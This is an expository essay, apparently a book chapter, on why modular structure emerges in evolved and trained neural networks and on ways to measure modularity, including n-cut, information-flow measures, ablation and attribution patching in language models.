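Non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, and the best of them usually perform better. According to Kashtan and colleagues, even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because links can be added between modules in so many ways that one nearly always helps.

They use a tiny model to show how changing goals can reverse this. A network receives two numbers and has to return two numbers. Its first output is a times the first input plus b times the second. Fitness depends mainly on giving the right output, minus a small charge proportional to a² + b². (The second output works the same way, with the inputs' roles exchanged.)

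Under the first goal, the inputs 1 and 1 must produce the outputs 1 and 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 will do. The modular solution ignores the second input, with a = 1 and b = 0, and its charge is 1. The tangled solution a = b = 1/2 is just as accurate and its charge is only 1/2, so it wins. Under the second goal, the inputs 1 and −1 must produce 1 and −1, which requires a − b = 1. If the network starts from zero and always moves to the nearest correct solution, it takes these steps:

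| | a | b | a + b (first goal needs 1) | a − b (second goal needs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a period with the first goal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| After a period with the second goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the modular solution satisfies both goals, so the network stays close to it as long as the goals alternate quickly enough. If the goals stop alternating, the network slowly loses its modules and drifts back towards a = b = 1/2, because every small step in that direction reduces the penalty.

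In this model, one network can satisfy both goals. That is impossible in the retina task, because "left and right" and "left or right" require different answers whenever there is exactly one object, so the network has to change every time the goal switches. Kashtan and colleagues also analysed goals whose best modules differ slightly. Modular structure still emerged, but they had designed the goals so that only a small change was needed.

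### A failed replication

In 2022 a group of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the retina experiment. Their networks were just as tangled under alternating goals as under a fixed goal, and changing the mutation rate, the population size or the method of selection made no difference. They used a simpler rule than the original for choosing which networks reproduced, and they left out the logic circuits. But they argued that if the effect is as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested, it shouldn't depend on such details.

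Their tentative explanation was that the networks had evolved to suit the switch itself. A modular network copes well with any new combination of the same subproblems. But if the same switch keeps recurring, a tangled network in which a few small changes turn "and" into "or" may do better. An experimenter could prevent this by drawing goals from a large set with the same subproblems and never using one twice. The group also said that their program might be unable to find modular solutions.

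Other attempts suggest that varying goals can produce modules, but not reliably. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, had already run alternating goals on the retina task and obtained modular networks, although the effect was weak when the goals changed too slowly. The 2005 result was therefore probably not a fluke of the original program. But *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated the genes of hosts and parasites with alternating targets, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes had to alternate. In an informal test on networks trained by gradient descent, varying the goal changed an improvised measure of modularity by about a fifth, but there were only about four runs.

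### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues were mainly interested in another cause, the pressure to keep connections short. Real connections take material, energy and time, and neuroscientists have suspected since the nineteenth century that brains are modular because evolution keeps their wiring short. To test this, Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "left and right" and added a connection cost. They placed each network's units where the wiring would be shortest, then added up the squared lengths of its connections, so a connection of length 2 counted as much as four of length 1. Correct answers always affected which networks reproduced, but the connection cost did so only a quarter of the time.

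The researchers ran each version 50 times, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations. To test how quickly networks adapt, they took networks that already solved one version of the task perfectly and switched them to the other.

| Typical (median) result | Selection for correct answers only | Selection for correct answers and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
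| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The left and right pixels ended up in different modules in 56 per cent of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. Evolution therefore produced few signs of modules when the task was fixed and connections had no cost, as supporters of integration would expect. But these networks were also slightly less accurate, so their tangled connections did not help them.

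To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks at nearly every level of modularity, so modules offer no advantage when only accuracy matters. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all modular. A connection cost can therefore lead evolution towards modules without any loss of accuracy. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Response time of lateral predictive coding and benefits of modular structures*, report a similar result for a small model of sensory processing. Networks they had divided into modules detected a hidden signal as quickly and as well as fully connected networks, with far fewer connections.

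The effect does not depend on the left-hand pixels being close together, since Q still reached 0.35 when Clune and colleagues shuffled the pixels' positions. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. The networks became modular only when having fewer connections helped them reproduce. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modules.

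The networks that adapted faster were more modular, but they also had fewer connections, which gave evolution fewer things to adjust. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Connection costs also raised Q on a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to answer whether any four pixels were black and so needed information from the whole picture. Clune and colleagues found that even randomly generated networks tend to score higher on Q when their connection costs are lower. Part of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 may therefore only reflect the networks having fewer connections. The separation of left from right is better evidence, because it matches the structure of the task.

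Clune and colleagues found the highest modularity when they combined connection costs with alternating goals. They suggest that connection costs create the first modules and that selection for adaptability then increases modularity. This would explain how modular organisms first arose, a question that Simon's argument about evolution left open.

### Which neurons share a job

Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts weights to reduce errors, rather than by mutation and selection. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out when each neuron in a network trained this way should represent a single variable. They call this modularity, though it is closer to specialisation because it concerns what each neuron does.

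Their theory assumes that a neuron's activity can't be negative and that the network uses as little energy as possible, where a neuron's energy is its average squared activity. Suppose a network has to record temperature and brightness, each on a scale from −1 to 1. In a modular code, one neuron's activity is the temperature plus 1 and another's is the brightness plus 1, so neither falls below zero. In a mixed code, one neuron records the sum and the other records the difference, both scaled down to keep the overall signal strength the same as in the modular code.

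The mixed code's energy depends on which combinations occur. If temperature and brightness can both be −1 at once, their sum can fall to −2, and the neuron that records it needs a large constant to stay above zero. If one variable is always 0 when the other is at an extreme, the sum never falls below −1 and a smaller constant is enough. With four equally common combinations, the total energy is:

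| Combinations of temperature and brightness | Modular code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | 3 | 2 |

If we plot every combination as a point on a graph and stretch a rubber band around the points, the best code is modular exactly when the band encloses a certain ellipse, which in this example is a circle of radius 1. The first four combinations form a square around the circle, while the other four form a diamond that cuts through it. Two variables can be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons, as long as their extreme values sometimes occur together. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from modular to mixed.

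Dorrell and colleagues proved this only for simple linear networks, but it also predicted much of what happened in more realistic ones. In one experiment, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. The neurons specialised in one question or the other when all combinations of answers occurred. They mixed the two heavily when the researchers removed combinations of extreme values, and much less when the researchers introduced equally strong correlations without removing those combinations. Without the limits on energy and negative activity, the neurons did not specialise even when the two answers were independent.

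The theory may also explain a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. In one experiment, rewards appeared in random places part of the time, and the grid cells recorded only position. In another, rewards stayed in the same few places all day, and the cells recorded a mixture of position and reward. The theory predicts this mixing because some combinations of position and reward never occurred in the second experiment. However, Dorrell and colleagues knew both results beforehand, and they say the theory still needs experimental tests. The theory also assumes that the network records everything perfectly. If small errors are acceptable, the network can ignore very rare combinations.

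Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, also found that whether modules form depends on the input. They trained networks on tasks where the right response depends on context. Separate groups of neurons formed only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning it varied in just a few independent ways. This did not require restricting the networks' wiring.

### Penalties on weights

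In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (October 2026) tested something like a connection cost in networks trained by gradient descent. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 units and learned five rules at once, calculating a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two binary numbers a and b. Training included a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushed the less useful ones toward zero.

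Shi and colleagues then disabled one weight at a time and measured how much each of the five answers changed. They used these changes to calculate a score that is higher when each weight mainly affects one rule. A faster approximation of this test gave the deepest of the three layers a typical score of 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. The first layer stayed much less specialised, probably because all five rules can use the same early processing. Unlike Béna and Goodman, Shi and colleagues had not divided the units into groups beforehand.

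"Connection cost" can mean penalties with opposite effects. Penalising the squares of the weights produced larger and less specialised parts than penalising their absolute values. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to zero lowers an absolute-value penalty by 0.1 but a squared penalty by only 0.01, so the squared penalty does little to remove weak connections. It also favours spreading strength over more connections. One connection of strength 1 has a squared penalty of 1, while two of strength 1/2 have a total penalty of 1/2. This is why the tangled solution won under a fixed goal in Kashtan and colleagues' small model.

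Shi and colleagues also recombined the parts. They fed the number a and the addition part's output into the multiplication part, and the combination calculated a(a + b) without further training. With stronger penalties, it did so at least as accurately as the whole network. Recombination also worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger.

The experiment made specialisation easy to find, because Shi and colleagues chose the five rules in advance and gave each its own set of outputs. Their score measures how specialised the weights are, but it is a poor measure of how much information the parts exchange. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also developed parts that worked best on particular rules, but it was tiny by current standards.

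Noise may have a similar effect to a penalty. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) used a penalty based on random noise that grows with the signal. The penalty made the connections modular, and the networks became more robust and better at handling new combinations of what they had learned.

### Modules from local competition

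Modules can also form without a changing goal or a penalty on connections. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a process that Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete proposed in 2025 and named peak selection. It needs only competition between neighbouring cells and a property that changes smoothly across the tissue.

A sharp boundary can form in tissue even when nothing in the underlying tissue changes suddenly. For example, each spot in a strip of tissue might be able to adopt either a coarse or a fine pattern. From one end to the other, the coarse pattern's strength falls smoothly from 10 to 6, while the fine pattern's rises from 7 to 9, so both have a strength of 8 in the middle. If the stronger pattern suppresses the weaker one, the first half of the strip becomes coarse and the second half fine.

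Grid cells come in distinct groups, each with its own spacing. According to Chandra, this process predicts the ratios between the spacings of neighbouring groups and fits the data better than earlier models. Dorrell and colleagues explain the same groups by energy efficiency. Both could be right, because one theory describes how the groups form and the other why they are useful. But the ratios don't show whether cells with the same spacing exchange little with other cells, as a module in that sense would.

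### Which causes matter in bodies, firms and trained networks

The evidence for connection costs in bodies is strongest where the connections are physical. Clune and colleagues cite evidence that evolution has kept the wiring of nervous systems short and that blood vessels also face pressure to reduce costs. Genes are not physically wired together. Extra regulation may slow a cell down or take up space on its DNA, but how much these costs matter is still unclear.

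Specialisation is a better candidate explanation for modules in gene networks. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated gene networks that had to produce new patterns of activity while keeping the old ones. Modules evolved because they prevented the patterns from interfering with one another. Animals are in a similar situation, since the same genes have to make both a liver and a pancreas. This explanation also doesn't require the environment to keep changing.

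The evidence from nature that varying goals produce modules is weaker. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, found that bacteria from more changeable habitats tended to have more modular metabolisms. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) later questioned this link. Even if the link holds, other differences between the bacteria could explain it, and their habitats may not change in the modular way the theory requires.

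No comparable experiment exists for firms. Clune and colleagues leave open whether connection costs explain the modularity of human communication networks. The closest thing to a test came in 2020, when offices closed and email networks then became slightly more modular. This fits the argument from communication costs, as does the weaker mirroring in open-source projects. Unlike natural selection, managers can create modules because they expect them to be useful later, so the argument that modules make change easier may explain more about firms than about bodies.

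In trained networks, the evidence suggests that modules arise from penalties that remove connections or limit activity, together with data in which the variables take their extreme values in all combinations. Ordinary training often penalizes squared weights, but this did much less to produce modules in Shi and colleagues' experiment. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, the penalty on the energy used by neural activity separates the variables, not the penalty on weights, and ordinary training usually doesn't penalize activity. On this evidence, we should expect ordinary networks to be less clearly divided into modules than the ones in these experiments, unless their size or data compensates for the missing penalties.

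## How modularity can be measured

Researchers need a way to measure modularity in ordinary networks, which nobody designed to have modules. They have tried measuring connections, comparing the activity of different parts, and disturbing one part to see how the others respond. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

### Connections

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents trained networks as graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Each unit is a point, and each weight between two units is a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value, so weights of 2 and −2 count the same. The graphs leave out biases, the constants that units add to their total input. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, each point stands for all the units that share a filter.

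They then searched for groups of units with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = the sum over all groups of [ strength of the lines leaving the group / strength of all line ends attached to its members ].

In the earlier example of two triangles joined by a single link, each triangle has seven line ends, one of which belongs to the link joining the triangles. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If the two connecting corners swap groups, it rises to 5/7 + 5/7, or about 1.43. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, which is 14 per cent for the good grouping and 71 per cent for the bad one.

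Unlike Q, the n-cut does not subtract the value expected by chance, and a search program can find a grouping in any uneven set of weights. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and searched again, 50 times for each network. They usually looked for twelve groups. Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random units, and some were pruned to remove 90 per cent of their connections.

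| Network | Strength leaving its group | After shuffling | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout and pruning | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| The same with an absolute-value penalty and pruning | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, dropout and pruning | 86% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, photographs, dropout and pruning | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

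Some of these networks are clearly more clustered than chance would explain, but that does not mean they consist of modules. Even in the digit networks with dropout and pruning, more than two thirds of the connection strength leaves its group, so it is hard to say that the groups exchange little.

Networks with an absolute-value penalty look the least modular compared with their shuffled versions, although Shi and colleagues found that such a penalty made parts more specialised. The measure may be misleading here, because when few connections remain, shuffling can detach small groups from everything else, and a detached group adds nothing to the n-cut. Filan and colleagues sometimes found such fragments in networks trained with a squared penalty, and they retrained those networks until the score was well above zero. The number of groups also affects the result. When Filan and colleagues looked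 for two groups instead of twelve, none of the digit networks was significantly more clustered than its shuffled versions.

The clustering seems to come from learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. When the researchers made the set small enough to memorise, the networks that memorised it were more clustered than their shuffled versions. The difference was also larger for networks that had to add two different digits shown side by side than for networks that saw two images of the same digit and only had to name it. This makes sense if separate groups of neurons process the two halves of the picture, as in the retina task.

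In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the groups have specialized functions. They built some graphs from weights and others from correlations between activations. They then disabled each group, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with that from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More of the groups than expected by chance ranked among the most damaging to disable. But in 13 of 20 combinations of network and grouping method, disabling a group did less damage on average than disabling random ones.

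Hod and colleagues also generated images to activate all the units in a group at once. This usually worked better for groups found from the graphs than for random ones, so their members probably respond to related features. But disabling a group rarely harmed the recognition of one class of object in particular. Graphs based only on weights did about as well as those based on activations, which is surprising because weights contain no direct record of how the network responds to real images. They recommend the method for finding groups worth studying, but it doesn't identify what a group does or what it exchanges with the others.

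### Connections that carry nothing

Suppose two units in one group always have the same activation, and both connect to a unit in another group, one with a weight of 5 and the other with a weight of −5. Their signals always cancel, but the graph still shows a connection of strength 10 between the groups.

A unit may also never activate. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If such a unit receives two numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies them by 20 and 30, and has a bias of −100, its total never rises above −50, so its output is always zero. The graph still shows strong connections into the unit, and probably out of it. Because the graph leaves out biases, we can't tell from it that the unit is useless.

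Comparing the outputs of units avoids both mistakes, though outputs can also be misleading. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates the modularity score Q twice for the same network, once from the weights and once from correlations between the units' outputs.

### Shared information

A unit may receive dozens of precise numbers and respond only to whether their total is above zero. In that case it distinguishes just two cases, however many numbers arrive. If the two cases are equally common, the unit's response carries one bit of information. If one case occurs nine times in ten, we can usually guess the response in advance, and it carries less:

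−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Mutual information extends this to two parts, B and C. It measures how many bits we learn about one by observing the other:

I(B; C) = the sum over all b and c of P(b, c) × log₂ [ P(b, c) / (P(b) × P(c)) ].

Here P(b, c) is how often B has the value b while C has the value c. If B and C are independent, P(b, c) equals P(b) × P(c), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is too.

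A network might count the ducks and the shadows in a picture using two completely separate parts. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts will tend to rise and fall together. In a simplified case, one part detects whether there is a duck and the other whether there is a shadow. If each is present in half of the pictures and the answers agree in 90 per cent of them, the mutual information between the two answers is about 0.53 bits, even though the parts exchange nothing.

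We could correct for this by subtracting whatever both parts could have learned from the picture, but that would remove too much. The input to an ordinary trained network determines everything inside it, so once we know the input, one part gives us no new information about another. Suppose one part factorises 8,633 and sends the result, 89 × 97, to another part that needs it. The factors follow from the number, so by this calculation the message contains no information, even though the second part can't do its job without it. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem for any variable that merely copies an earlier one. Such a variable can strongly influence a third, and the corrected measure will still be zero.

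### Intervention

To tell whether B sends anything to C, we can change B and see whether C responds. CallumMcDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts written with two colleagues, proposed a measure of modularity based on this idea. (This is the group that could not replicate the retina experiment.) They would first run the network normally and record how often B takes each of its values. Then they would run it again, setting B to values drawn at random from that record, whatever the input. The information that B sends to C is

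I(B → C) = the sum over all b and c of P(b) × P(c | do(B = b)) × log₂ [ P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ].

The "do" means that someone set B to b rather than observed that B was b. Setting the duck detector at random doesn't affect the shadow detector, so P(c | do(B = b)) equals P(c) and the measure correctly gives zero bits. If we replace the factors of 8,633 with those of another number, the part that uses them behaves differently, so the measure counts the message.

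The formula is close to one that Ay and Polani published in 2008, which *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) sets out. The 2022 proposal compares C's response with its behaviour in normal operation, while Ay and Polani compare it with C's average behaviour while someone sets B at random. A very simple network shows that this difference matters.

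Suppose A is a coin toss, 0 or 1, and B copies it. C receives both and outputs 1 if they differ. In normal operation A and B never differ, so C always outputs 0. If we set B at random, C outputs 1 half the time. The 2022 formula divides by the probability of a 1 in normal operation, which is zero, so the result is infinite. Ay and Polani's formula gives zero bits, because C outputs 1 half the time whichever value we choose for B.

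Janzing and colleagues used this kind of network to criticise Ay and Polani's measure, and proposed a different measure. They imagine cutting the wire from B to C and feeding C random values from B's usual distribution instead. For each value of A, they then compare C's behaviour before and after the cut. With the wire cut, C has the right value only half of the time, and the measure gives one bit.

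| Network | Mutual information | 2022 proposal | Ay and Polani | Janzing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C each copy A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B copies A, C copies B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B copies A, C compares A with B | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 bit |

Cutting the wire gives the most sensible answers in these three cases, but it requires more knowledge, because the researcher must know which other signals reach C. This is easier in a trained network, since its wiring is fully known. According to *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020), it also remains unclear how well any measure based on interventions describes an undisturbed system.

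### From information flow to a modularity score

The 2022 proposal would use the measure of what B sends to C to score a whole network. It would split the units into two groups in every possible way and measure the information exchanged between them each time. The two groups that exchange the least are the modules. The score is the average exchange across all splits divided by the smallest exchange. If the average is 12 bits and the smallest is 3 bits, the score is 4.

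A group with a single unit exchanges little because it is small, so lopsided divisions need a correction, which the proposal doesn't specify. If the best division exchanges nothing, the score is infinite. The number of divisions also grows too fast to try them all, from 524,287 for a network of 20 units to about 10⁹⁰ for one of 300. The proposal suggests estimating the average from a random sample and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm or a stand-in measure that takes less computation.

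Estimating the probabilities is also difficult. Activations can take any value, so the group planned to sort them into about ten ranges and count how many fall in each. That works for one unit, but twenty units with ten ranges each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, and almost none of them would occur in the training data.

CallumMcDougall and colleagues said they had no proof that their formula was right and had checked it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. They were least sure which values to give B and how often. They also did not know how to treat modules that extend over several layers and send information both ways, or how to choose the number of modules. They had begun to doubt that modules are groups of units.

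### Disabling parts

Ablation, or disabling a part, is a cruder intervention but much easier to carry out. If disabling part A ruins task A and leaves task B intact, part A may be a module for task A, or task A may just be harder, so that any damage affects it first. Psychologists who study brain injuries therefore look for a double dissociation, in which disabling part A harms only task A and disabling part B harms only task B. Difficulty alone can't explain that pattern. For example, some patients can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and at least one could recognise faces but not objects.

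In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) measure double dissociation with an index. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results counted as zero. Suppose disabling part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while disabling part B lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A perfect double dissociation would approach 1.

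The result of disabling part of a network depends on how the researcher disables it. Setting the part's activations to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and performance may suffer for that reason alone. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by replacing the activations with those the same units produce for a different input.

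Redundancy can hide a module from such tests. A surgeon who removed either kidney from a healthy person and watched for kidney failure would conclude that neither was necessary. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built an artificial network with known backup pairs, in which disabling one member did little and disabling both removed the function. Testing pairs revealed the backups but was less reliable at finding parts that contribute more together than separately. Raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 more than halved the error in predicting the effects of other ablations. But a function might have more than one backup, so finding them could require testing larger groups, and a thousand units form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

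### Units or directions

All these methods assume we know what the elements of a module are. They are cells in a body and people in a firm. In a neural network they seem to be units, but that may be wrong.

Suppose a network carries out two independent computations, with results x and y. One unit could hold x and another y. Alternatively, the first unit could hold (x + y)/√2 and the second (x − y)/√2, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees on a graph of the two activations. If x is 3 and y is 1, the activations are then about 2.83 and 1.41. No information is lost, because later units can recover x by dividing the sum of the activations by √2, and y by dividing their difference by √2.

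| What we disable | x as recovered | y as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| First unit | 1 | −1 |
| Second unit | 2 | 2 |
| The direction that holds x | 0 | 1 |
| The direction that holds y | 3 | 0 |

Both units respond equally to x and y, and disabling either one spoils both results, so the network looks thoroughly mixed when we examine it unit by unit. Disabling directions instead gives a perfect double dissociation. To disable the direction that holds x, we change both activations together so that x becomes zero and y stays the same. A computation may need several such directions, which together form a subspace.

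Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces in networks of 256 units trained on eleven tasks. They compared two unrelated tasks, one in which the network had to point in the opposite direction to a stimulus and one in which it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. The units' output was always positive in some networks and ranged from −1 to 1 in others.

| How the researchers chose the parts | Index with positive outputs | Index with outputs from −1 to 1 |
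|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces, after stretching and skewing as well | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The second kind of network has no modularity when measured by its units, but its two tasks are fairly separate. The difference between the columns fits Dorrell and colleagues' theory that neurons specialise partly because their activity can't be negative.

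With so much freedom to choose directions, a researcher might find modules in any network. Saha and colleagues ran several checks for this problem. When two tasks shared most of their work, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the index never rose above about 0.05. In other networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the trained method reached 0.26, compared with 0.001 for randomly oriented directions with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for directions trained on shuffled answers. So the method seems to find separation that is already there. However, it has only been shown to split two functions at a time, and someone has to choose them.

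The motion and colour networks also show that finding shared information doesn't establish how a network uses it. In each network, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, and another did the same for colour. Disabling either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks evidently relied on a larger subspace that included these directions.

### Measuring the width of an interface

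None of these measures directly gives the width of an interface. The n-cut and Q compare connections without measuring how many bits they carry. Double dissociation shows that either of two functions can survive the loss of the other, but it doesn't show how much information passes between them when both are working.

The width of an interface is different from the size of the effects that pass through it. For example, the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch had a narrow interface with the airbags but was strongly coupled to them.

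A good measure would count the bits that the receiving part responds to when inputs are typical of normal use. It would have to disturb whole sets of signals at once, so that backups could not hide a channel, and work with directions as well as units. It would also need to apply the same count within each module, because an interface is narrow only compared with what goes on inside. The wire-cutting measure comes closest, but nobody can yet calculate it exactly for large groups of units.

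Measures based on connections are the easiest to apply to firms and bodies. Zuzul and colleagues calculated Q from emails, and MacCormack and colleagues traced links between files, though neither group measured what the links carried. Shared information misleads in firms and bodies, as it does in networks, because two parts can respond to the same cause without communicating. Two departments may both get busier before Christmas, and two organs may both respond to the same hormone.

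Researchers can intervene in bodies, within limits. Doctors can inject a hormone and measure the response, and a transplanted pancreas shows which connections the organ can work without. Firms are harder to experiment on, since no company would let researchers replace a department's reports with random ones for a month. Office closures in 2020 disrupted thousands of firms, but they changed nearly every link at once, so they can't show what one department contributes to another.

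## Do trained AI models contain specialised parts?

In learning to predict the next piece of text, a large language model picks up grammar, arithmetic and some understanding of how people behave. Its training doesn't normally penalise connections or activity. If specialisation depends on such penalties, as several experiments on small networks suggest, the same units should contribute to all of these abilities.

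### A method from brain research

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing people's brain activity when they read sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, made the same comparison in language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked out the 1 per cent of units whose activations rose most for sentences. Disabling these units badly damaged the language abilities of all ten models in which they tried this. One model then continued "The quick brown fox" with little except the word "fool". It finished the sentence correctly when the same number of randomly chosen units were disabled instead.

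AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success finding units specialised for other abilities. They found reasoning units in only three of the ten models, and units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, in only four.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the search in 11 language models and five models that also accept images. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about photographs that no longer matched reality, and for maths units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Disabling the most responsive 1 per cent of units lowered scores no more than disabling random units. On one maths test, disabling the least responsive units lowered scores the most. Disabling the maths units also lowered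 theory-of-mind scores more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did.

Either reasoning has no units of its own or this method misses them. A unit that is more active during hard sums may just be responding to longer numbers and have no effect on the answer. Ten stories of each kind is also a very small sample. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had another model write 100 new examples of each type of story, and with these they did find causal evidence of theory-of-mind units.

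Tsvilodub and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether theory of mind shares its units with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. (Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want you to close the window.) They found evidence that it does, but call it only suggestive. Across 48 models, scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than tests of general language ability did. General reasoning ability could still explain part of this. But if the two abilities do share units, we should look for units that serve a family of related tasks instead of a single one.

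### Attribution patching

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 46 tasks. Eight tasks were on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are much less capable than the best current ones.

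Han and colleagues looked for units that affect the answer, using a method called attribution patching. It needs pairs of problems that are almost identical but have different answers. After "The keys on the table", for example, the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both versions and record the activation of every unit.
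2. For the first version, measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is".
3. Calculate how much this preference would change if each unit's activation changed slightly. This is the unit's gradient.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the unit's two activations.

Three invented units show how the scores work.

| Unit | Activation after "keys" | Activation after "key" | Gradient | Score |
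|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unit B responds most strongly to the plural but hardly affects the verb. Unit C affects the verb but responds equally to both versions. Only unit A responds differently to the two versions and also affects the verb.

The score estimates how far the preference for "are" would fall if someone replaced the unit's activation with its value from the other version. It is an estimate because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. Attribution patching scores all the units at once, while replacing activations one at a time would take a separate run for each unit, and one of the six models has about 2.3 million units.

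### How much the tasks overlap

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each unit's scores over all pairs of problems and listed the top 0.1 per cent of units, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between every two tasks' lists by dividing the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

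If each list had 1,000 units, two tasks in the same domain would share about 229 of them and two tasks in different domains about 58. Two random lists would share about one. Tasks in different domains therefore have largely different units, but they share far more than they would by chance.

The same pattern appeared in all six models. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps, the groups came close to the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But the specialised units for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers rather than in separate regions, though language units also appear in the early layers.

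Specialisation is strongest among the most important units. When the lists covered the top 5 per cent of units instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but they also include more units that are used in several domains.

### What happens when the units are disabled

Because the scores are estimates, Han and colleagues also ran ablation tests. They disabled the top units for one task while the model worked on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

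| Domain whose units they disabled | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

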